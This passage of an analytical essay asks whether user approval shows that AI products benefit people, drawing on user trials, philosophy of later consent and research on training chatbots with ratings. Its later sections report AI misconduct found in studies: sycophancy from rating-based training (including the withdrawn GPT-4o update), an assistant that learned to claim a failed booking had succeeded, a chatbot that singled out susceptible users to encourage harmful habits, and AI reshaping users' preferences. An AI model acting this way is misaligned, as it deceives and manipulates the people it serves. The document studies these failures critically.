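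In another trial, reported by Greg Kestin and colleagues in 2025, 194 physics students at Harvard each studied one topic in class, with group exercises and instructors on hand, and another at home with an AI tutor. The researchers had instructed the tutor to lead students through a problem one step at a time rather than give them the solution. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged and motivated.

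The Harvard students took their tests right after each lesson, so the trial does not show how much they remembered by the end of the year. It also does not show that engagement is generally a good guide to learning. The Turkish students who received hints overestimated how well they had done, even though their chatbot was also designed to make them do the work. But if the features that make a tutor pleasant also make students think, their approval is at least some evidence that they are learning.

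### Where approval and benefit rose together

In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, 453 professionals, such as marketers and consultants, did two short writing tasks typical of their jobs. All of them did the first without AI, and a random half had access to ChatGPT for the second. Those with access took 40% less time, and graders from their own professions scored their work 18% higher. They were also more satisfied with the task, and two weeks later they were twice as likely as the others to be using ChatGPT in their real jobs.

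A 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot for mental-health treatment, also found high approval alongside better outcomes. Michael Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either to use Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Those who used it had a larger drop in symptoms and rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist. Users reported both their symptoms and the strength of the bond, so fondness for the chatbot could have influenced what they said about their symptoms. People on the waiting list also knew they were going untreated, which may have made them more pessimistic.

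In all these successes, users were in a good position to judge. Noy and Zhang's professionals had just done a similar task without ChatGPT, the time saving was large, and they could read the finished text. METR's programmers had no such comparison, and their tasks varied so much in length that a 19% change would have been hard to notice. People with depression can misjudge their own mood, but nobody else has better access to it.

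The AI also pleased these users by doing what they needed. In the sycophancy experiments, by contrast, people liked the AI for agreeing with them, but agreement doesn't make advice useful. In the Turkish classrooms, the ordinary chatbot gave students correct answers when they needed practice finding them. Before collecting any ratings, a company can look for such conflicts by asking what users will be able to see when they rate the product, and whether a version that helped them less could please them just as much.

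A trial in which approval and benefit both rise may still not show whether a person's approval indicates that she benefits. Suppose an assistant saves 60 of a company's 100 employees an hour a week each and adds half an hour of work for each of the other 40, for an average saving of 0.4 hours. Suppose also that 80 employees approve of it, including 48 of the 60 who gain time and 32 of the 40 who lose it. The company would correctly find that most of its staff like the assistant and that it saves time overall. But because 80% of each group approve, an employee's approval gives no indication of whether the assistant saves her time. To find out whether approval is informative about individuals, researchers have to compare each person's opinion with her own results.

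We can't estimate how often approval misleads by counting the studies on each side, because researchers study flattery when they suspect that it pleases people without helping them, and they test writing assistants because they expect them to help. Most of the studies were also short. The professionals in Noy and Zhang's study produced better texts with ChatGPT, but they wrote with it for less than an hour, so the study does not show how a year of relying on it would affect how well they write without it.

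| Study | Design | Measure of approval | Measure of outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 16 programmers; AI allowed at random on 246 tasks | Belief about time saved | Time taken | Felt 20% faster, were 19% slower |
| Naveed and Fain | Four versions of one AI; two studies of about 200 people | Respect, satisfaction and trust | Accuracy under pressure, tested separately; quality of emails | Most accurate version least liked; emails equally good |
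| Cheng and colleagues | 2,405 people; supportive or critical replies | Quality, trust and willingness to return | Willingness to repair a conflict | Supportive replies preferred; less willingness to repair |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Over 500,000 rated conversations; no random assignment | Thumbs up or down | Danger of disempowerment, as graded by AI | More thumbs up where danger was higher, fewer where users regretted acting |
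| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 students; ordinary chatbot, hints or no AI | Belief about learning and exam performance | Exam score | Ordinary chatbot: 17% lower score, unnoticed by students |
| Kestin and colleagues | 194 students; each used an AI tutor and attended a class | Engagement and motivation | Test score | Both higher with the tutor |
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals; ChatGPT for a random half | Satisfaction and later use | Time taken and graded quality | All improved |
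| Heinz and colleagues | 210 adults; chatbot or waiting list | Bond with the chatbot | Self-reported symptoms | Strong bond and fewer symptoms |

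## Whether the earlier or the later judgment counts

Using an AI system may change what users care about, even if they understand it and judge its results correctly. Suppose that Ana, the translator who refused an AI feature in March and kept it in May, used to take pride in finding the right words for each client. After a year of approving the AI's drafts, she cares less about wording and more about finishing by four. She knows how good the drafts are, nobody has flattered her, and she can switch the feature off. She says sincerely that she is glad to have it, and she has gained by her new values, though she has lost something by the values she held before.

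The user's preference for the feature is endogenous, meaning that the feature itself helped to produce it. Her choices conflict, so Bernheim and Rangel's method cannot settle which judgment counts. Philosophers have studied the same problem in decisions about children, schooling and medical treatment, where people often defend a choice by predicting that someone will later be glad of it.

### Being glad afterwards

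Harman (2009) opens *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* with an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She realized that if she worked, she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work. This looks like good reasoning, and most people use it.

The same reasoning seems to fail in other cases. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can predict that she will love the child and be glad he exists, but it doesn't follow that she should conceive now. Similarly, parents can predict that if they refuse a cochlear implant for their deaf baby, a device that lets many deaf people perceive speech, they will love the adult he becomes and won't wish him different.

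Some failures are easy to explain. A drug might warp a person's perceptions so that she is happy with terrible choices, or misleading evidence might convince an explorer that a wasted journey was worthwhile. Harman sets such cases aside, because the young mother and the deaf child's parents will be neither unreasonable nor misinformed. She then states a principle that would make the reasoning valid, which she calls Reflection for Desires:

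A person should prefer something to be true now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it to be true, and that she will then be no worse informed and no worse a judge of value than she is now.

A similar rule for beliefs is plausible. If I know that tomorrow, with better evidence, I will think a bridge is unsafe, I should think so today. I always want my beliefs to be true, and the truth stays the same overnight, so I can treat my later self as an expert.

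Harman argues that Reflection for Desires is false because preferences have no such fixed aim. Once the girl has a son, her love for him makes it reasonable to prefer that he exists, even though she can see that her life would have gone much better if she had waited. Before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so the same preference would be unreasonable.

Harman also thinks it can be reasonable to prefer an outcome that is worse in every way one should care about. She bases this claim on the implant case and on the assumption that being deaf is considerably worse than hearing. Many deaf people reject this assumption, as does Howard (2015) in *Transforming Others*. The argument against Reflection for Desires does not need this assumption, because the case of the fourteen-year-old is a counterexample by itself.

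A simpler problem is that the girl will be glad whatever she does. If she waits until her twenties, she will love the child she has then and be glad she waited. The reasoning therefore supports both conceiving now and waiting. Harman also rejects the weaker view that either choice is reasonable when a person will be glad either way, because conceiving at fourteen would still be unreasonable.

People also can't decide by asking which option would make them gladder. Harman imagines a mother of four who can barely support her family and knows that a fifth child would leave them all much worse off. She would be gladder to have had the child than to have refrained, because prudence "does not stir the same passion" as love.

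The reasoning works when the same fact explains both the choice and the later gladness. Harman should spend an extra evening on the paper because that will make it better, and she will be glad she did for the same reason. She thinks this is the usual situation, so being glad is normally some evidence of having chosen well. Gladness is not good evidence if it is unreasonable or comes from misleading information, attachment to someone, or being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

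Much approval of AI probably resembles the case of the paper. An accountant who is glad that an AI checked her spreadsheet because it found an error has good reason to use it again. But Marek, who talks to a chatbot instead of phoning his friends, may be glad because he is attached to it, and he could be attached to it even if his life had not improved. A woman who has written with AI since she was twelve may be unable to imagine the writer she might have been without it. Harman adds that someone who doesn't know of such a problem may reason well and simply be unlucky. Marek might have that excuse, but a company that designed his chatbot to win his affection would not.

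### Better off, as judged by themselves

Governments and companies face the same question when they steer people's choices. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommended steering people, without removing any of their options, to make them better off "as judged by themselves". The phrase leaves open whether people should judge before or after they are steered.

Sunstein later distinguished three kinds of case. In one, people know what they want and the nudge helps them get it, as when text messages remind a man with heart disease to take his pills. In another, people want help with self-control, like a smoker who wishes he could quit and manages it once cigarette packets carry pictures of sick smokers. The timing of the judgment hardly matters in these two kinds of case, because people approve of the nudge both before and after it.

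The timing of the judgment matters when people have no settled preference beforehand, or when the nudge changes the one they had. Mary, for example, likes whichever health plan she ends up in. Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation. He has it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and refuses if his doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. Either way, he believes he decided correctly.

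Sunstein concedes that in these cases "there is no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis". Someone has to ask directly which option is better for Mary, for instance by comparing the cost of each plan with the care she is likely to need. He also suggests finding out what well-informed people choose when they have to make an active choice.

In his reply to Sunstein, the economist Robert Sugden argued that the problem is worse, because Thomas's judgment could change again after the doctor has steered him, which Sunstein assumes it won't. On the way to the operating theatre, Thomas might look at a website that presents the same facts in the opposite way, and wish he had refused. If his judgment depends on what he has just read, he has no single later judgment to consult. Anyone applying Thaler and Sunstein's test would have to choose between the contexts in which he might judge, and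 couldn't use Thomas's own opinion to do so because it changes with the context. Sugden thinks Thaler and Sunstein can avoid this problem only by assuming that Thomas has a hidden preference unaffected by framing, which is the assumption he had criticized with Infante and Lecouteux.

The same difficulty affects surveys of AI users. A programmer surveyed just after her AI assistant has fixed a bug may say she is glad to have it. If the survey comes just after she has failed a job interview that tested her without it, she may say she regrets ever using it. Both answers would be sincere judgments made later, after use.

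Sugden and Sunstein also disagreed about how common self-control problems are. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% said they had some such problem. Sugden replied that the question set a very low bar and that its opening words, "Many people believe", nudged people towards yes. He preferred to count how many people use a tool that restrains them. One British betting firm let its 2.7 million online customers lock themselves out of their accounts, and they locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or one for every 900 customers. By contrast, most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment kept the limits they had set on their phones. The use of such tools evidently depends on the product and on how the company offers them.

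A natural fix is to require approval both before and after. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, considers a man who values a childless life but would come to love being a parent. If only his later judgment counted, a government could nudge him into adopting a child against his present wishes, knowing that he would thank it. Requiring his approval beforehand as well would prevent this. But Pettigrew also gives a case in which a man approves both before and after, yet has done badly. The numbers are how highly he values each life at each time.

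| When he judges | Value of a childless life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Later, if he adopts | 8 | 12 |
| Later, if he does not adopt | 120 | 128 |

A man deciding whether to adopt a child slightly prefers to adopt. Afterwards he values his life as a parent at 12 and the life he would have had without the child at 8, so he would say he was glad he adopted, even though he now places very little value on the life he has. If he had not adopted, he would have mildly regretted it but valued his life at 120. Asking him whether he would go back shows only which of the two lives he prefers, not how much less he now values both.

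Pettigrew's solution is to average a person's valuations over time. If the man gives his present self three times the weight of his future self, adopting scores

¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

which is less than the 120 for remaining childless, so nobody should nudge him to adopt. However, the same method approves of nudging the man who didn't want a child. Suppose he now values a childless life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 once he had adopted. With the same weights, adopting scores 38 and remaining childless scores 12. Adopting wins as long as his future self has more than a thirtieth of the weight.

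This is a serious weakness if the method is used to judge products. A company could get its chatbot to pass by making users care about it intensely, since their new enthusiasm would outweigh their earlier doubts. Pettigrew allows people to give little weight to a future self whose values seem alien to them. That would protect a user who had thought about the matter in advance, but he acknowledges that people often haven't set such weights.

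Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the test gives no unique answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with either choice. They think direct measures of welfare may provide a unique answer, although it is hard to compare very different lives on a single scale. Growing up with an AI companion may be a life-changing experience, unlike letting software draft a letter.

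### Consent that comes later

Another defence of later approval treats it as a form of consent. In 1972 the philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parents' restrictions on their children as a wager that the children will eventually recognise that the restrictions were wise. He called this "future-oriented consent" because it depends on what a child will come to welcome.

Rosemary Carter applied the idea to adults. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, based the justification for interfering with people for their own good on their actual consent. According to Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, Carter allows the person to consent explicitly before or after the interference. She also counts a person who is disposed, afterwards, to consent if someone asks her or gives her a relevant piece of information. Carter (1974), in *A justification of paternalism*, had excluded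 consent that someone obtains by "warping" a person's preferences, or that rests on missing information or a logical error.

Warped preferences are excluded because an intervention can itself cause people to approve of it. John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient give up one philosophical belief for another. The patient may later endorse both the new belief and the treatment, but Rawls thought this irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist had acted rightly. The psychiatrist can only say that the patient will be glad because of the treatment, which explains her gladness but doesn't justify what he did.

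Howard adds a grimmer example, a supposedly true story about an old clown from the Fratellini circus family. The clown recalled on Paris television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown saw nothing wrong with this, but his approval does not make it right to break a child's legs.

Howard nevertheless thinks Rawls dismissed later approval too quickly. All our values have causes, including upbringing and luck, and parents shape their children's values without asking permission. Whether later approval counts depends on how the intervention led to it. A woman whose parents made her learn the piano may love music for reasons she can explain without mentioning her parents. Ana might also have such reasons. If finishing by four lets her eat with her children, she can defend her new priorities without pointing to the feature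 that led to them.

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, goes further, arguing that the standard objections to subsequent consent apply equally to prior consent. Wishful thinking can make a future ordeal seem milder than it will be, just as nostalgia can with a past one. People waver before an intervention as well as changing their minds after it. Someone could also brainwash a person into agreeing beforehand, but nobody concludes from this that prior consent is worthless. In Chwang's view, brainwashing is wrong because it bypasses a person's reasoning, whether the consent comes before or after.

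He admits that he doesn't say exactly which causes of consent are legitimate. This matters for AI systems because much of what raises acceptance falls between teaching and brainwashing. A default, for example, bypasses a user's reasoning less completely than Rawls's psychiatrist does, but it doesn't give her a reason to accept.

Chwang's defence also supports the argument from acceptance less than it first appears to. By consent he means not minding something, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, which is different from being glad of it. When a graduate student cited one of his drafts and asked permission afterwards, Chwang had no wish to be cited but did not mind. In another of his examples, thugs knock out a traveller, who therefore misses a plane that later explodes. She is glad she missed it but can still demand compensation. If users don't mind an AI feature that a company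 switched on without asking, the company may have done them no wrong, but it cannot conclude that they benefited.

Later disapproval also has limited authority. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* considers Mill's example of stopping a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge. Stopping him was justified even if he later condemns his rescuer, provided nobody knew he would object. Once he has objected, stopping him again would be wrong. On this view, people's later judgments matter more for how others may treat them next than for whether the original decision was right.

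### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which form when people unknowingly stop wanting what they cannot have. He thought such preferences were a poor guide to welfare. If we judged only by what the fox wants, we would conclude that keeping the grapes from him does him no harm.

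Elster distinguished this process from learning. A preference that someone acquires by learning about both options should survive when both become available again, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse. Suppose a school replaces its human tutors with AI, and a year later the pupils say they wouldn't want a human tutor. The school could bring the tutors back for a term. If pupils rush to sign up, their earlier answer was probably sour grapes. If they try the tutors and return to the AI, their preference probably came from learning, although they may also have become used to getting answers quickly.

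Elster also argued that if people are free to take either option, their preference cannot be merely the result of lacking a choice. This is a reason to trust the approval of users who can easily leave a system. It is no reason to trust the approval of the insurance clerk whose employer requires her to use an AI assistant, and it is a doubtful reason to trust Marek's, since he is free to phone his friends but they may no longer answer.

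Other philosophers have defended adaptive preferences. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many of them are rational, and that the test is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. A woman who will never be a concert violinist does well to care about something she can achieve, and it would be strange to tell her that achieving it doesn't count. In the same year, Elizabeth Barnes criticized the view that deaf people who prefer their lives to hearing ones have talked themselves into that preference.

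Harman agrees that a deaf person's preference for being deaf need not be misguided. She still thinks we cannot infer from it that being deaf is as good as hearing, because people can reasonably value what has made them who they are, even if an alternative would have been better. Likewise, a user's new preference for an AI system may be sensible, and a reason to let her keep it, without being evidence that she was right to start using it.

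### The reversal test

Later approval may be unreliable, but so may people's first refusal, which could come from status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a check in *The Reversal Test*. People who think it would be bad to increase some quantity are asked whether it would also be bad to decrease it. If they say yes, they need to explain why the present amount can't be improved on, because most possible amounts are not the best one and it would be a coincidence if we already had it. If they have no good explanation, we have reason to suspect bias.

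Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Most people who think raising it would be harmful would also think lowering it would be harmful. They might have a good reason. Evolution may have produced the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. The change itself may do more harm than good, or be too risky.

They add a second thought experiment to separate the disadvantages of changing from the merits of the result. A poison enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage, but a safe therapy can raise intelligence by just enough to compensate. Using the therapy seems right. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than they were before the poison. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this, which suggests that higher intelligence was never bad in itself.

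Doctors at a hospital could apply the basic test to themselves. Suppose an AI writes 40% of their notes, and they oppose both raising the share to 60% and lowering it to 20%. Before the hospital had the AI, they opposed letting it write any. They may have a good explanation, such as having just spent time learning to check its work. If they don't, both their earlier refusal and their present approval are suspect, so the test doesn't automatically favour either judgment. It also works best for quantities that can go up or down. Ana could use it to decide how many letters a week the AI should draft, but it is less suited to deciding whether to have the feature at all, because that choice has no opposite direction to try.

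### Whether people would have approved of the alternative

The cases of Harman's fourteen-year-old, Mary and the clown all raise the question of whether the person would have approved equally of the alternative if she had got that instead. Howard argues that predictions of a person's later attitudes can help to justify a decision only if we consider her attitudes in all the relevant possible futures. The clown would very probably have been glad of sound legs if his father had not broken them, so his approval of his broken legs gave his father no reason to break them.

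When people would approve equally either way, as Mary would, the likelihood ratio of their approval is 1. Nobody can observe the same person in two futures, but researchers can test for this by comparing groups. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one of which had much more reliable service than the other. Both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and 5.8% chose the reliable service. The groups may have had different needs, but those needs are unlikely to have matched their existing service so well.

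Random assignment removes that doubt. In another experiment they describe, students filled in a questionnaire and were randomly given either a mug or a large Swiss chocolate bar. They could then swap, but about 90% kept what they had. If the two groups were the same size, the shares who kept the mug and the chocolate add up to about 180%, so at least about 80% of students would have kept whichever gift they received. Bostrom and Ord point out that some may have become attached to their gift, which need not be irrational. But those students would presumably have become attached to the other gift too if they had received it.

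A company could test an AI assistant in the same way. It could give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its staff and spend the same amount on extra clerical help for the other half. Three months later, it would ask everyone whether they were glad of their arrangement.

| Glad of the assistant, among those who got it | Glad of the clerical help, among those who got it | Share of all staff who would be glad of either |
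|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 60–80% |
| 80% | 40% | 20–40% |
| 80% | 10% | 0–10% |

In all three rows, the company could truthfully announce that 80% of users were glad to have the assistant. This is a fairly good reason to think the assistant is better than clerical help in the bottom row, but no reason to think so in the top row.

The result depends on what the assistant is compared with. A company could make its assistant look good by comparing it with a worse one, so the comparison should include whatever people would otherwise have had, which may be no AI at all. Ana was content without the feature in March and is content with it now.

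One option may be better even if people would approve equally of both. The fourteen-year-old would be glad either way and should still wait. Someone therefore has to look at other evidence, such as Ana's hours, her income and whether her clients stay. Unequal approval is more informative, but it can favor the worse option, as it would for Harman's mother of four. The company should therefore also ask both groups how their work and lives are going, without mentioning the assistant. Pettigrew's unhappy parent would say he was glad he had adopted, and only a general question about his life would reveal how little he had come to value it.

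## User approval as a training signal

When a developer trains an AI assistant on its users' ratings, the assistant changes in whatever direction raises the ratings, which doesn't happen when a company only surveys its staff about an assistant. Users' approval may then be poor evidence that the assistant serves their interests, even if it was fair evidence before the training.

### How ratings become behaviour

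To train a chatbot on user approval, a developer collects users' reactions to its replies, trains a second AI model to predict those reactions, and then trains the chatbot to write replies that the second model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart emoji that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply.

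Only about one reply in a thousand got a heart, so the researchers assembled a set of a million replies in which 10% had one. They used it to train a small language model to estimate the chance that a given reply would get a heart. They needed this predictor because users never see most of the replies that a chatbot writes during training. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each prompt, and the researchers adjusted it to make the best-scoring reply more likely. They repeated this about 10,000 times on large batches of prompts. Scores for helpfulness and safety, from models trained on the judgments of paid annotators, also helped determine which reply was best.

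Many developers ask people to choose between two replies instead. The predictor, or preference model, then gives every reply a score, and the scores imply how often people will prefer one reply to another:

chance of preferring reply 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of reply 2 − score of reply 1))

If the first reply scores 2 and the second scores 1, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the first. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't include people's reasons for their choices, so a reply preferred because it is correct can get the same score as one preferred because it flatters the reader.

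### Why fair evidence can fail once an AI trains on it

Suppose that a user's approval of a reply, A, is the sum of how well the reply serves her interests, S, and everything else that affects her rating, B, such as its tone or her mood:

A = S + B

Each is measured from its average, so a score of 0 is average. If S and B are independent and both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of service from approval is

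expected S given A = A × Var(S) ÷ (Var(S) + Var(B))

Var is variance, a measure of how much a score differs from reply to reply. The fraction is the share of the variance in approval that comes from service. If Var(S) is 3 and Var(B) is 1, the fraction is three quarters, and a reply with approval of 4 has an expected service score of 3. If Var(B) is 9 instead, the fraction is one quarter and the expected score is 1.

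With the first set of numbers, a developer can safely use ratings to choose among replies the chatbot already writes. The highest-rated of four replies will average about 2.1 on approval and 1.5 on service, compared with 1.8 on service if the developer could choose by service directly. The highest-rated of a thousand will average about 6.5 on approval and 4.9 on service. The more replies the developer can choose from, the better the highest-rated one will serve users on average.

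Training can break this relationship because it changes how the chatbot writes. Suppose the chatbot learns to compliment the user in every reply, which adds 4 to B and leaves S unchanged. A reply with approval of 4 now has an expected service score of ¾ × (4 − 4) = 0, but a developer still using the old formula would expect 3.

Flattery can also leave users worse off. Suppose each round of training adds 3 to B but subtracts 1 from S, because the chatbot stops pointing out people's mistakes. Approval still rises by 2 each round, so training continues in that direction.

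| Rounds of training | Average approval | Service expected from the old formula | Actual service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.5 | −3 |

A developer can't tell from ratings alone whether training has made an assistant more competent or just warmer. The second is more likely when warmth is easier to improve than competence. It is probably easier to make a chatbot warmer than to make it better at medicine, so training on ratings of medical advice is risky. Warmth raises ratings less in programming, because a programmer who runs the code will soon mark down a friendly assistant whose code fails.

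In Meta's experiment with hearts, user approval rose while another measure of quality fell. Han and colleagues first checked their predictor of hearts on ten versions of the chatbot that they had not trained to earn hearts. The predicted changes in hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the real changes. They then trained two new versions, one with a small weight on predicted hearts and one with a larger weight. In a live test, the first got 9.7% more hearts than a version trained without predicted hearts, and the second got 28% more. Their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

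Some of the extra hearts came from replies that said goodbye. Users often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The version with the larger weight used the word in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed nonsense. Goodbyes stopped being a sign of a pleasant conversation once the chatbot began saying them regardless of how the conversation had gone.

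The helpfulness score is itself a prediction of what annotators would approve of, so its fall doesn't prove that users were worse off. The correlation of 0.95 shows that the researchers could predict hearts, but not whether hearts go to the replies that benefit people.

Meta had a related problem with its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) reports that the preference model favoured one new version over its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, while the figure for successful versions was usually 50–65%. In a live test, the new version barely changed how many people engaged with the characters, and those who did engaged 2.9% less. Meta has since treated 65% as an upper limit. This protects against chatbots that exploit errors in the preference model, but a chatbot could stay under the limit and still gain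 real engagement without benefiting its users.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

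OpenAI later gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

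The weight of a signal can matter as much as its content, because changing the weight can change which reply scores higher even when users' opinions of the replies stay the same. Suppose a candid reply scores 5 on the main signal and 2 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 3 and 6. If thumbs ratings count for a quarter as much as the main signal, the candid reply scores higher, 5.5 to 4.5. If they count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 9 to 7.

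OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and the company published no figures separating their effects. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how much of the flattery came from training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The episode is much better evidence about tests based on approval. Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because it took the positive signals from users as evidence that the update would benefit them, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

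Users' reactions also helped OpenAI correct the mistake. It monitored user feedback, among other things, in the two days after the launch, before it decided to act. A company that ignored its users might have taken longer to notice the problem.

### Learning which users are easy to please

An average rating can also hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), other AI models played the users and gave the ratings. The researchers chose situations in which what pleased a user might not serve her interests. In one, an assistant tried to book a ticket and failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. Through training, the assistant learned to tell her that the booking had succeeded.

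In another set of conversations, users asked for support with personal problems, and some of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to identify them from the information it had about them. It encouraged their harmful habits but still gave the other 98% sensible advice.

Suppose 1,000 people use such a chatbot and 20 of them are susceptible. Of the other 980, 80% approve of it throughout. Among the 20, approval rises from 50% to 100% as the chatbot learns to tell them what they want to hear. The developer sees overall approval improve slightly, from 79.4% to 80.4%, entirely because of the users the chatbot is harming.

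Adding standard safety examples did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect it. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training ended the false confirmations in the booking task, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and instructed them to reward bad behaviour. Their experiments show that this kind of training can produce an AI that singles out susceptible people, but not how often this happens in real products. The simulated ratings are somewhat plausible, since real users of Claude gave more thumbs up to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

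### When the AI can change what people want

The equation A = S + B takes a user's interests as given. Ana, the translator, came to care less about wording after a year with an AI that drafted her letters, so what would satisfy her depended partly on the AI. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends a standard model of decision-making to cover such cases.

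The standard model, a Markov decision process, consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the AI, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their model has these parts:

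- a set of world states, s
- a set of cognitive states, θ
- a set of actions, a
- the probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) that action a leads to a new world state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state, which gives the score that a person in that state would give the step

Because the AI's actions can change θ, they can change the standard by which the person scores them.

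In the researchers' example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob scores the first day of conspiracy theories at −100, but that day converts him, and he scores each later day of them at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, ten days of conspiracy theories total 800. An AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's daily scores will therefore convert him if it has at least three days. The original Bob never wants to be shown the theories and the converted Bob always does, so no behaviour is best by both standards.

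Carroll and colleagues conclude that the scores alone may not determine which influence is good. Suppose the AI gets a man to go for early-morning swims, which he hates on the first day and loves from then on. His scores could be exactly the same as Bob's, but most people would be glad that the AI had persisted, so it isn't obvious that the original Bob is right.

They compare eight objectives that a developer might give an AI. The table puts each in plain words.

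| Objective | What the AI aims for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The highest total of the scores people give at each moment | It pays to turn people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The best outcome as people judge it at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation pays even sooner |
| Initial reward | The best outcome as people judged it at the start | It can hold people to views they would have outgrown, or make them miserable in pursuit of an old ambition |
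| Natural-shifts reward | The best outcome by the preferences people would have developed without the AI | It gives up on helping people develop better preferences, and can still push them in bad directions |
| Constrained real-time reward | The best real-time scores possible without altering how preferences develop | It rules out good influence as well as bad, and often leaves only doing nothing |
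| Myopic reward | The best score for the next step alone | Influence that works at once, such as clickbait, still pays, and the AI can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | The best outcome by one set of preferences that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and pursuing it can still change people for the worse |
| ParetoUD | An outcome that every version of the person rates at least as highly as doing nothing, and that can't be improved for one version without costing another | If the versions disagree enough, only doing nothing qualifies |

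Judging an AI by people's initial preferences can lead it to act against their later ones, even though this standard seems to give it no reason to change what they want. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he doesn't expect it to make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life, but the AI keeps him in it because that is what he originally wanted.

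Training on ratings is close to the final-reward objective, because people rate a reply after it may have influenced them. ParetoUD, the researchers' proposal, avoids relying only on this later judgment by giving every version of a person a veto. Both the Ana who loved finding the right word and the Ana who wants to finish by four would welcome a tool that caught wrong dates in her letters, so ParetoUD would allow it. It would not allow the morning swims, because the version of the man who hates them would object.

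Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective can solve the problem. They find it somewhat reassuring that people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

### Rating a reply after its consequences

Some proposed fixes deal with users who have their facts wrong, and others with users whose values change. Mistaken users are the easier problem, because a developer can wait to ask for a rating until the user knows how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this with simulated outcomes, since real ones can take months and may hurt people.

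In one experiment, two shopping assistants were trained on ratings from an AI model that played the customer. The customer rated one assistant straight after the conversation, and rated the other only after choosing what to buy and learning from a simulation whether the product had the feature she needed. An assistant can raise an immediate rating by exaggerating how good a product is, but exaggerating doesn't help with the later rating because the assistant can't control the simulated result.

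The researchers then tested both assistants on 200 people, whom they told to look for products with a particular feature, such as a very high-resolution screen. They scored benefit as −1 for buying a product without the feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a product with the feature, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest such product.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
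|---|---|---|
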